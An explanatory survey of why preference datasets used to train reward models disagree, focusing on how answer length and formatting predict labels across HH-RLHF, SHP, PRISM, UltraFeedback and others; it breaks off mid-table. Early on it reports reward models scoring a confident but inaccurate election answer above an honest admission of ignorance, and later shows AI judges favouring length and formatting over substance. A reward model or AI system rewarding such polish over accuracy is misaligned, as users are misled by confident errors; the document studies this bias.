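# How response length and style drive disagreement between preference datasets

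## What does it mean for two preference datasets to disagree?

A preference dataset is a collection of judgements about which of two answers is better. Each record, or preference pair, contains a prompt, two answers and a label that marks the preferred one. Developers of language models use these records to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score well. They often merge several datasets, and the preferences in them can conflict. For example, jokes may help an answer win in one dataset and hurt it in another. Part of this disagreement is about length, formatting and tone, and has little to do with what the answers say.

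*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two answers to a request for help in understanding US presidential elections. In one, the assistant apologises, admits that it does not know and suggests a web search. The other cites a government website and explains the Electoral College at some length, but it puts the total number of electors at 270, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270 to win. The people who wrote the answers had marked the honest one as better, but reward models at the AI company Anthropic scored the other much higher. Because the answers differ in length, polish, confidence and accuracy all at once, a label that records only the choice does not show the reason for it.

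### From pairs to a score

The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that turns paired comparisons into scores. The chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) gives the training penalty for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual label. The penalty is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total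 penalty, so any property that distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones can earn a higher score, whether it is accuracy or bullet points. Real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and the model has to capture all of these in one score per answer.

A source is one preference dataset, with its own prompts, answer generators and labellers. Pooling means merging several sources to train a single reward model. One reason to pool is coverage. *RightDiff* (2026) combines four public sources, about 109,000 pairs in all, to cover conversation, mathematics and code. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) mixes public and in-house data to reach 82,000 pairs.

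Accuracy is another motive for pooling datasets. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, trained one reward model on their own dataset and another on that dataset plus three older ones. Pooling raised average accuracy on four test sets of human preferences from 66.8% to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by four to seven points on the three test sets whose training data had been added to the pool, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on the fourth, which came from a dataset neither model had trained on. In this case, pooling seems to have improved the model's fit to the added sources but hardly improved its judgement outside them.

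### Who supplies the labels

The labellers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were paid crowdworkers who chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they looked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which counts as the worse one. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Anthropic researchers who labelled a sample of the same pairs agreed with the workers about 63% of the time.

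The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses Reddit readers' votes instead of hired labellers. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair replying to the same post, and the votes decide which comment is preferred. Stanford describes the labels as collective preferences. Stevens (2023) explains in *Predicting Helpful Responses* that older comments have had longer to gather votes, so the compilers used pairs in which the later comment got more support despite being less visible.

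LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a public website where visitors compare chatbots. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose simple comparisons because they saw no way to get so many people to follow one grading rubric. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

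Some projects recruit participants in order to know who is judging. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate chatbot answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

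An AI judge is a language model that labels the data in place of a person. In UltraFeedback, built by Cui and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each mark. Of the six datasets, UltraFeedback has by far the most explicit description of what makes a good answer.

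### Three places where a difference can enter

It is tempting to read a disagreement between LMArena and HH-RLHF as a disagreement between website visitors and crowdworkers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, give a reason for caution. They write a preference dataset as the product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two answers, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and both answers)

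Only the last factor concerns how people judge. The other two vary a great deal between sources.

| Source | Who wrote the prompts | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Mostly Anthropic's own models |
| SHP | Reddit users | Other Reddit users |
| LMArena | Website visitors | Two models that the platform picks |
| PRISM | Participants, many of them steered towards values or controversy | A pool of 21 models with instructions to stay within 50 words |
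| Community Alignment | Researchers and annotators | Mainly one model with instructions to write answers that represent diverse values |
| UltraFeedback | Existing instruction collections | Four models from a pool of 17 |

Two preference datasets can disagree because their prompts differ, even if the same people label both. If labellers like bulleted lists in assembly instructions but dislike them in letters of condolence, they will tend to favour lists in a dataset of practical questions and reject them in a dataset of personal troubles. In real data, annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject answers that brought up environmental sustainability. They may have done so because the answers strayed from the request, rather than because of their values. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, people had asked for a stylish outfit for a formal event or for help with building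 a first website.

Datasets can also disagree because their answers differ. Chiang and colleagues count an average of 79 tokens (words or fragments of words) per answer in HH-RLHF and 269 in LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the mix of answers in LMArena also changes over time because the platform adjusts which models it shows as new ones arrive and old ones are retired.

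A subtler problem arises when style is correlated with quality. Suppose the stronger models write more lists in one dataset, while the weaker models write more in another. Labellers who care only about accuracy will then appear to like lists in the first dataset and dislike them in the second. Cui and colleagues tried to guard against this in UltraFeedback by including models of several sizes from the same family, so that the same style would appear at different levels of quality.

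The answers in a dataset also limit which preferences it can reveal. A feature is a measurable preference if it differs between the two answers often enough for the dataset to test it, and an expressed preference if it predicts which answer the labellers chose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone struggling with a loss. Some users would want an answer that speaks to their faith and others a secular one, but if the model only writes secular answers, the labels can't show this difference. When they sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, the set included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

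PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction for starting conversations about values. Yet Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differ from one another mostly in tone and in whether the model engages with the topic, while Community Alignment's differ mostly in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice on mindset. They attribute this to how each project generated its answers. Kirk and colleagues also imposed a word limit on PRISM's answers, partly so that length would not confound the ratings. PRISM's participants therefore rarely saw answers that differed much in length, so a weak effect of length in PRISM and a strong one elsewhere would be little evidence of whether those participants care about length.

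### Two meanings of "conflict"

Two preference datasets disagree most literally when they contain opposite labels for the same pair of answers. This is hard to observe because datasets seldom share pairs. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt, according to Zhang and colleagues. Community Alignment has at least ten on 2,582 of its prompts, but any disagreement among them is within one dataset. In a rare exception, Driss and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabel 155,577 pairs on which Arena users had already voted. The prompts and answers are identical, so any difference in the labels comes from the judges. They wanted to learn how much weight each training example deserves, but the same design would suit a study of judges' tastes.

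Even when two datasets label the same pair of answers, one opposite label is weak evidence that their annotators have different tastes. Suppose two groups have the same taste, and 70% of people in each would choose answer A. Two people drawn at random, one from each group, will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Detecting a difference in taste therefore requires averaging over many labels.

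So most studies instead measure whether a feature has opposite effects in two sources. Researchers estimate how much the feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning in each source. A cross-source conflict exists when the feature helps in one source and hurts in the other. If it adds twenty points to the win rate in one and five in the other, the sources differ in strength but do not conflict. Movva and colleagues compare seven datasets along these lines. As they acknowledge, such effects are correlations, so the cause may be something else that accompanies the feature.

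In HH-RLHF, reward models that Bai and colleagues trained mainly on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and vice versa. This shows that the two kinds of data were opposed, since accuracy would have been near 50% if they were merely unrelated. A reward model trained on both still learned to favour help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones, because the prompts contained enough information to distinguish the two situations. Opposite preferences are harder to reconcile when the prompts look alike and only the labellers' tastes differ.

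### Style and substance

A style attribute is a property of an answer's presentation, such as length, lists, bold text, emoji or informal tone. Substance is what the answer says or does, including its accuracy, its relevance and whether it refuses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) makes a similar distinction when it classifies why annotators disagree about the same pair of responses, based on 100 sampled disagreements from each of two datasets. It counts verbosity and format as response style, where individual taste matters more than content, and puts refusals in a separate category.

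Some attributes are hard to classify as presentation or substance. Informal tone is presentation in a recipe, but in a reply to someone in mourning it may affect whether the answer is any good. Hedging can be a verbal habit or an accurate report of uncertainty, and in the second case deleting it would make the answer less true. Completeness is substance, but it nearly always takes more words, so a preference for complete answers will look like a preference for long ones. The election pair has most of these difficulties, because "I don't know" is brief and unhelpful but is also the honest part.

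Where the line between style and substance falls affects the result of any attempt to separate them. The usual method is style control, which adds differences in style attributes to a regression on the labels so that the other effects describe answers of equal style. For example, if labellers in one source reward refusals and labellers in another penalize them, the gap might arise because refusals are short and the two groups prefer different lengths. In that case, it should disappear among answers of equal length. If it only narrows, length explains part of it. If it stays as wide as before, the explanation has to lie in the prompts, in other features of the answers or in what the labellers value.

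## How much of each dataset's labels does length alone predict?

The simplest test is to predict, from length alone, that the longer answer in each preference pair won. The length agreement rate is the share of pairs where this prediction matches the label. A rate of 50% means that the prediction does no better than chance overall, and a higher rate means that longer answers win more often than they lose.

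Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated this rate for three datasets and found 55.7% for WebGPT, 59.6% for Stack Exchange and 63.1% for RLCD. WebGPT contains about 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human annotators. The Stack Exchange data pairs answers to the same technical question and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. For RLCD, a language model wrote both the preferred and the rejected reply, using instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the rejected one, so the label records which instruction produced which reply. Because no one judged the replies, the highest of the three rates describes how a model writes when asked to be unhelpful, rather than any reader's preference for length.

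These rates are more substantial than they look because the labels are hard to predict by any method. Reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on the full text reached 61.5% accuracy on WebGPT, 70% on Stack Exchange and 80% on RLCD. Guessing gives 50%, so the length rule's gain over chance is about half the reward model's on WebGPT (5.7 points against 11.5) and Stack Exchange (9.6 against 20), and 44% of it on RLCD (13.1 against 30). Singhal and colleagues do not make this comparison, and it is only a rough guide because the rule and the reward model may be right about different pairs.

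### What a rate near 50% can hide

Length can matter even when the length agreement rate is close to 50%, because opposite effects can cancel. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset ask for explanations, and the longer answer wins 75% of the time. The other half ask for quick facts, and the longer answer wins 25% of the time. The rate is exactly 50%, yet anyone who knew the type of prompt and which answer was longer could predict 75% of the labels. A strong effect in a small group also barely changes the overall rate. If the longer answer wins 95% of the time in a tenth of the pairs and half the time in the rest, the rate is only 54.5%.

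*Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) reports that, in preferences tailored to different personas, preferred and rejected answers are about equally long overall, but the preferred ones are clearly longer in the group concerning AI professors. Singhal and colleagues found a related pattern when they sorted training pairs by how much higher a reward model scored the labelled winner than the loser. On most pairs, the two scores were nearly equal. The labelled winner was usually the longer answer where the model scored it much higher, and usually the shorter answer where the model scored it much lower.

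The rate also gives a three-word gap the same weight as a 300-word gap. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and AI judges on multilingual answers, the longer answer's advantage grew with the gap up to 100 words, then shrank, possibly because the models produced gibberish in long answers in some languages. When the gap was between 40 and 100 words, AI judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people favoured it slightly more. Even with the same judges, two datasets could therefore have different agreement rates because one contains mostly small gaps and the other mostly large ones.

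A high length agreement rate is ambiguous too, since the longer answer may also be the better one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) pairs outputs of known quality, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of its pairs. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, so they must have chosen the longer one at almost the same rate, and those labels can't show whether they were responding to quality or length. The researchers then replaced the weaker outputs with versions longer than the better ones and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. The better output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so length, or something that came with it, evidently accounted for much of the original preference. The researchers warn that longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and that rewriting an output to a target length can change its quality.

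### Measuring the signal in bits

An agreement rate does not show how much the rest of the text adds. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, address this with a quantity called usable information. (They are a different team from the makers of Community Alignment.) Usable information is the number of bits by which a given family of models can reduce its uncertainty about the label from a given input:

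I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is the label and X is the input, for instance a prompt with its two answers. H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label without the input. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best model in the family assigns to the actual label when given no input. H(Y | X) is the same average when the model is given X.

If answers A and B win equally often, a model without the text can do no better than assign each a 50% chance, and H(Y) is one bit. Suppose a model with the text assigns one answer in each pair a 70% chance of winning, and that answer wins 70% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.88 bits, so the text supplied 0.12 bits.

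How much information is usable depends on the model. Encrypting the text would destroy no information, but a small model could no longer use it. Zhang and colleagues used T5-base, a small language model. They trained one copy with the input and one without, then compared the probabilities each assigned to the correct labels on held-out pairs.

A second formula measures what the text adds once the model already knows the length difference, L:

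I(X → Y | L) = H(Y | L) − H(Y | L and X)

These definitions give four tests of an attribute and a check that the text is informative at all. Because the estimates are noisy, Zhang and colleagues treat any estimate below 0.01 bits as zero. The table gives their results for length in SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments. For the last two tests, they removed length differences by repeating the shorter comment until it was as long as the other.

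| Test | Question | Passes if the estimate is | Result for SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | Does the full text predict the label? | Above 0.01 | 0.117 bits, passes |
| Applicability | Does the length difference alone predict it? | Above 0.01 | 0.066 bits, passes |
| Sufficiency | Does the text add nothing once length is known? | Below 0.01 | 0.069 bits, fails |
| Exclusivity | Is there no signal left in comments of equal length? | Below 0.01 | 0.031 bits, fails |
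| Necessity | Does the original text add anything to the equal-length version? | Above 0.01 | 0.073 bits, passes |

Length thus predicts Reddit votes and adds information that the equal-length text lacks, but it does not fully account for the votes. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested whether voters favour rarer words. Word rarity provided only 0.006 bits of information across SHP, although it passed the test in some specialist forums, such as the one for science questions.

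In the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose between a model's replies, the length difference provided 0.037 bits of information about the choice, and the text added 0.079 bits once length was known. For T5-base, length was therefore a little over half as informative about a crowdworker's choice as about a Reddit vote. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect of length is more prevalent in web data than in crowdsourced data. This is still a hypothesis, because the comparison has only one dataset of each kind, and the two also differ in their prompts and in who or what wrote the answers.

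### Half the signal or a third of it

Length's share of the predictable signal is the information in the length difference divided by the total. In theory, the information in the length difference and the information left after accounting for it should add up to the information in the full text, because the text determines the length. In SHP they add up to 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 bits for the full text.

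One reason, suggested by the formulas, is that adding the two quantities cancels H(Y | L) and leaves the information available to a model that sees both the text and the written-out length difference. T5-base may be poor at counting words, in which case writing out the number helps. Estimation error also plays a part, since the exclusivity and necessity results should also add up to 0.117 but come to 0.104.

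| Source | Length alone | Text beyond length | Sum | Length's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.135 | 49% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | 0.037 | 0.079 | 0.116 | 32% |

The sums and shares are calculated from the published estimates, and Zhang and colleagues do not report them. Using SHP's full-text figure of 0.117 as the total would raise its share to 56%, but they give no such figure for HH-RLHF's helpfulness half, so the sum allows a fairer comparison. Given errors of this size, the safest summary is that the share is about half for SHP and about a third for HH-RLHF.

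The exclusivity test gives a lower estimate of how much the text adds beyond length. In SHP, 0.031 bits remain when both comments are made the same length, less than half of the 0.069 bits that the text adds when the model is given the real length difference. Some of the text's value may therefore depend on length. For example, a list of sources might count for more in a long comment than in a short one. But repetition is a crude way to equalize length, because it makes the shorter comment strange to read and a model could still use the repetition to detect which comment had been shorter.

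### A large share of a small signal

A balanced label holds one bit, so 0.066 bits is 6.6% of the uncertainty in SHP's labels, and 0.037 bits is 3.7% of the uncertainty in HH-RLHF's. For T5-base, the full text of SHP removes less than 12% of the uncertainty in SHP's labels. Length accounts for a large part of the little that the model can predict, but this doesn't mean that length decides half of Reddit votes.

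Bits are easier to interpret when converted to accuracy. A predictor that is right 55% of the time, and equally confident about every pair, provides 0.007 bits. At 60% accuracy it provides 0.029 bits, about four times as much, because the number of bits grows roughly with the square of how far accuracy is above 50%. A predictor whose confidence varies between pairs is right less often for the same number of bits, so the length difference could predict at most about 65% of labels correctly in SHP and about 61% in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF.

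The conversion also works in reverse. If the two answers appear in random order, an agreement rate sets a minimum for the information in length, because knowing the size of the length gap can only add to the information from knowing which answer is longer. The minimum is 0.009 bits for WebGPT, 0.027 for Stack Exchange and 0.050 for RLCD. Based only on which answer is longer, WebGPT would fall just short of the 0.01-bit threshold.

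*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares a baseline model with two versions trained on curated data, using 150 prompts. The trained versions wrote 340 and 335 words on average, against 152 for the baseline. The correlation between the length difference and the winner was 0.355 in one comparison and 0.245 in the other. Both are statistically significant, but when squared they show that length accounts for about 13% and 6% of the variation in which model won. The paper acknowledges that some of this may be an intended effect of the training.

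The rest of the bit is partly noise that no model could predict, such as fatigue or an accidental click, and partly signal that T5-base misses. Movva and colleagues trained much larger reward models, with three billion parameters, and measured how well they predicted labels in five sources. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that the model gives answer A a higher predicted probability in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that A lost. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.716 for LMArena, 0.722 for PRISM, 0.769 for Community Alignment, 0.789 for HH-RLHF and 0.833 for Reddit.

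The Reddit figure comes from a newer version of SHP, from which Movva and colleagues kept only pairs where the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. Clearer wins are easier to predict. They had also removed questions with objectively correct answers from every source. These figures therefore can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' bits, but they show that the amount of predictable signal differs between sources. The same number of bits from length would be a larger share of the signal in LMArena than in Reddit. The shares of a half and a third also depend on T5-base as well as on the datasets. A larger model should extract more signal from the text but little more from length alone, so length's share probably falls as the model improves.

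### Ratings in PRISM

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They reanalysed PRISM, whose participants rated up to four answers to the same opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Their sample has 29,347 answers and 1,396 participants. The regression has the form:

rating = conversation + features of the answer + model + screen position + error

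The conversation term removes anything that all the answers to a prompt share, such as a generous rater or an easy question. The model term removes each chatbot's average appeal. Seven of the twelve features are rough text measures of qualities that participants had ranked in an earlier survey, such as relevance and creativity. The other five are properties that the survey did not cover: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and refusal language.

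Of the twelve features, length had the strongest association with ratings, even though PRISM's designers had told the models to keep to 50 words. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so doubling a short answer counts the same as doubling a long one. Still, 5.56 points is modest compared with the gap between participants' ratings of the best and worst answers in a conversation, which was typically 52 points.

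Chen and colleagues also report R², the proportion of the variation in ratings within a conversation that each version of the regression explains.

| Included in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| Model and position only | 0.195 |
| With the seven measures of surveyed qualities | 0.226 |
| With the five features the survey left out | 0.231 |
| With all twelve features | 0.256 |

The five features that include length add 0.036 to the first version, or 0.030 if the other seven are already present. No version adds length by itself, and the other four features share the 0.036, so length alone adds at most that much to the first version. This figure could understate the role of length, because if participants liked a chatbot partly for its longer answers, the model term already accounts for that part. About three quarters of the variation remains unexplained with everything included, so, as with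 SHP, even the strongest predictor can explain little of the total.

In later turns, participants chose between two answers from the same chatbot, which makes the comparison stricter. The length effect in those turns was 1.84 points per standard deviation, about a third of the first-turn effect. Some of the first-turn effect may therefore reflect other differences between chatbots' answers that correlate with length on a given prompt.

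The average effect of length in PRISM can also hide opposite tastes. When Chen and colleagues let the effect vary between participants, it averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17, with ratings and length both in standardized units. If the effects follow a normal curve, as such models usually assume, roughly 9% of participants favoured shorter answers. Written comments support the view that these differences are real, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings.

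### Nearly equal lengths in HH-RLHF

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed all of HH-RLHF and found almost no difference in average length between preferred and rejected texts. Preferred texts averaged 956 characters (median 739) and rejected ones 940 (median 716). This result is compatible with the 0.037 bits that Zhang and colleagues found in the helpfulness half, although the two seem to conflict.

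First, these averages probably include the conversation before each reply. The sample records that Oprea and Bâra print contain whole dialogues, and Chiang and colleagues give an average HH-RLHF reply length of 79 tokens, which would be only about 300 characters. Both texts in a pair include the same conversation, so its length cancels in the subtraction and the 16-character gap is still valid. But that gap is closer to 5% of the reply's length than to the 2% that the two averages suggest.

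The two studies also cover different data. Oprea and Bâra include the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where annotators may prefer a short refusal to a long, dangerous answer. This could offset a preference for longer answers in the helpfulness half.

A difference in average length is also a poor guide to how often the longer answer wins. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in nine pairs, where it is 10 words longer, and rejected in a tenth, where it is 90 words longer. The preferred and rejected answers then have the same average length, but the length agreement rate is 90%. The same limitation applies to *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), which found no discernible difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, whether people or an AI judge ranked them.

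Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model the word or character count as a separate input alongside the text, and its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. Toxicity scores raised it to 0.80 and similarity to the prompt to 0.79, so length was one of the weaker additions. The text already contains its own length, but the model, like T5-base on SHP, seems not to have fully extracted that information without being given the number.

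### Datasets without a length-only figure

Published length-only baselines are hard to find for some of the most widely used sources, including UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3-Preference and the recent LMArena releases. Zhang and colleagues found that T5-base could extract only 0.0247 bits of usable information from the full text of UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, which is less than it could extract from the length difference alone in SHP. A length-only model might do better on UltraFeedback than T5-base did with the text, because length can be easier to use when it is given as a number than when the model must infer it from the text.

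*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, each labeled by at least three annotators. Responses average 1,695 characters, with averages from 1,157 in the multilingual part to 2,101 in the coding part. These figures combine preferred and rejected responses, so they don't show which were longer. In their LMArena regressions, Movva and colleagues control for the difference in word count but report the effects of other features. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that winning answers to clinical questions are systematically longer, but it doesn't give a rate that could be compared with other datasets.

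The missing agreement rates would be easy to calculate because the datasets are public and contain both answers. After excluding ties, it would be enough to count the pairs in which the longer answer was preferred. HelpSteer3-Preference also records how much better annotators thought the preferred answer was, so it could be used to test whether length predicts clear wins better than narrow ones.

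### Which results can be compared

The three agreement rates can be compared directly because they use the same method. The two estimates in bits can also be compared directly because they use the same method and model. An agreement rate can be converted into a minimum number of bits, but this allows only a loose comparison between the rates and the estimates in bits. The PRISM coefficient depends on its rating scale and on how much answer length varied under the word limit, so it is useful mainly for comparing features within PRISM. The HH-RLHF gap in characters does not give a win rate and cannot be compared with any of the other figures.

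| Source | Labeller | Measured by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | Singhal and colleagues | Length agreement rate | 55.7% |
| Stack Exchange | Website users' votes | Singhal and colleagues | Length agreement rate | 59.6% |
| RLCD | No judge; the generating instruction sets the label | Singhal and colleagues | Length agreement rate | 63.1% |
| SHP | Reddit users' votes | Zhang and colleagues | Usable information in length, T5-base | 0.066 bits |
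| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | Crowdworkers | Zhang and colleagues | Usable information in length, T5-base | 0.037 bits |
| HH-RLHF, all | Crowdworkers | Oprea and Bâra | Average gap, preferred minus rejected | 16 characters |
| PRISM | Recruited participants | Chen and colleagues | Rating change per standard deviation of length | 5.56 points |

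## Why do length and formatting matter more in some datasets than in others?

An attribute such as length predicts a dataset's labels better when the two answers differ in it more often and when labellers react more strongly to the difference. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports both figures for MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences. In 58.7% of its judgements, one answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one wins 73% of the time. Only 26.4% of judgements compare an answer that uses Markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold text) with one that doesn't, but the Markdown answer also wins about 73% of the time. If either answer were equally likely to win in all other judgements, choosing the longer answer would be right 63.5% of the time and choosing the Markdown answer 56%. Length improves on chance by more than twice as much because the answers differ in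 length more often.

The way a project generates its answers determines how often they differ in length and formatting. How labellers react to those differences depends on who they are and what instructions they are given.

### Where the answers come from

PRISM sampled its answers independently from 21 models, using a setting that makes output more random, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values. Movva and colleagues compared the answers without using the labels. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words.

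In PRISM, the features included firm opinions (prevalence 23%), refusal to give a personal view on controversial topics (20%) and a neutral, formal tone (10%). In Community Alignment, they included practical steps instead of advice on mindset (15%) and recommendations off the beaten path (13%). A likely reason for the contrast is that PRISM's responses came from 21 models with different habits of tone and refusal, while Community Alignment's came from a single model and varied only in the ways the request specified. Differences in the prompts might also explain the contrast, but the labellers' tastes can't, because the comparison didn't use their labels.

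A dataset with a fairly uniform style can still contain a strong preference about style. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs had a win rate 48 percentage points lower than answers of equal length written in bullet points. The penalty for mentioning sustainability was smaller, at 34 points. Using one model probably reduced the number of pairs that could reveal the preference for bullet points.

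Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, keeping the prompts and changing the answers. They studied a cheap way to build preference pairs without a judge. A larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as preferred. The table compares five datasets built this way with the original, in which many models wrote the answers and an AI judge ranked them.

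| Source of the answers | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Pool of models with an AI judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

The five datasets without a judge have the same prompts and labelling rule, and nobody's taste affected the labels, so the range from 44% to 87% comes from how the models write. A researcher who saw only the labels might wrongly conclude that the Gemma dataset's annotators love long answers and the OLMo dataset's annotators slightly dislike them.

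A short calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the larger model uses lists in a share p of its answers and the smaller model in a share q, independently of each other. Someone guesses that the answer with a list is the preferred one, and tosses a coin if both answers or neither have one. The guess is right with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

Suppose a dataset pairs answers from two models and always labels the larger model's answer as preferred. If the larger model uses lists 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, guessing that the answer with a list is preferred, and choosing at random when both or neither have one, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make list use less predictive. When the answers come from a varied set of models, the model that uses more lists wrote the preferred answer in some pairs and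 the rejected answer in others, so the differences in list use tend to cancel. They cancel completely only if list use is unrelated to quality across the models. If stronger models also write longer answers, as Curci and colleagues acknowledge, length will still predict the label however many models contribute.

Formatting gaps between the two models can also cancel out when averaged across subjects, as opposite length preferences can. If the larger model uses more lists than the smaller one for mathematics and fewer for letters, a reward model could still learn to favor more lists in mathematics and fewer in letters.

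In the OLMo pairs, length did not help identify the preferred answer, but formatting did. Curci and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell preferred answers to school mathematics problems from rejected ones, based on 11 style features, such as bold text and hash marks, that did not include length. The classifier's AUC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another, and one of these was an OLMo 2 pair. An AUC of 1.00 means that formatting alone separated the two models' answers perfectly. Style can therefore be informative even when the length agreement rate is near 50%.

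### Who labels

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counts words and formatting in four sources. LMSYS-Arena is an early release of votes from the website now called Arena. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges 258 models' answers to 805 prompts against its own. RLHFlow-Preference pools several datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback. Each cell in the table gives the figure for preferred answers, then the figure for rejected answers.

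| Source | Labeller | Average words | Contain bold text | Contain a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Arena | Website visitors | 192 / 160 | 7.6% / 4.5% | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 42.8% / 16.8% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 3.2% / 2.6% | 34.5% / 27.9% |
| RLHFlow-Preference | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 2.4% / 1.7% | 15.0% / 10.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and people both favour length, bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is typically stronger. AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 labelled, fits this pattern. Its preferred answers are 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% in LMSYS-Arena, which people labelled. But in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, they are only 13% longer. The difference for lists, measured as a ratio, barely depends on the labeller, since preferred answers contain a list 23% or 24%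 more often than rejected ones in all three datasets.

Even with the same AI judge, preferred answers contain exclamation marks more often than rejected ones in AlpacaEval (23.3% vs. 21.8%) but less often in UltraFeedback (22.5% vs. 24.0%).

AlpacaEval's large gaps may be partly due to its design. One of the two answers always comes from GPT-4, so if GPT-4's answer usually wins or usually loses, any habit that distinguishes its writing will predict the label. Curci and colleagues describe the same shortcut for the case where both writers are fixed.

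Single examples have the same weakness. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, Zhang and colleagues show two answers to a request for five countries that start with S. Both answers give five correct countries, but the preferred one is a numbered list and the rejected one is a line of names separated by commas. The preferred answer is also longer and begins with "Sure", so the list may not be why it was chosen.

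To isolate the effect of each format, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained it and removed only that format. They made 200 pairs of original and stripped answers for each format, using prompts from LMSYS-Arena. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the two answers in each pair against each other, with ties counting as half a win.

| Feature removed | Win rate of the version that kept it |
|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
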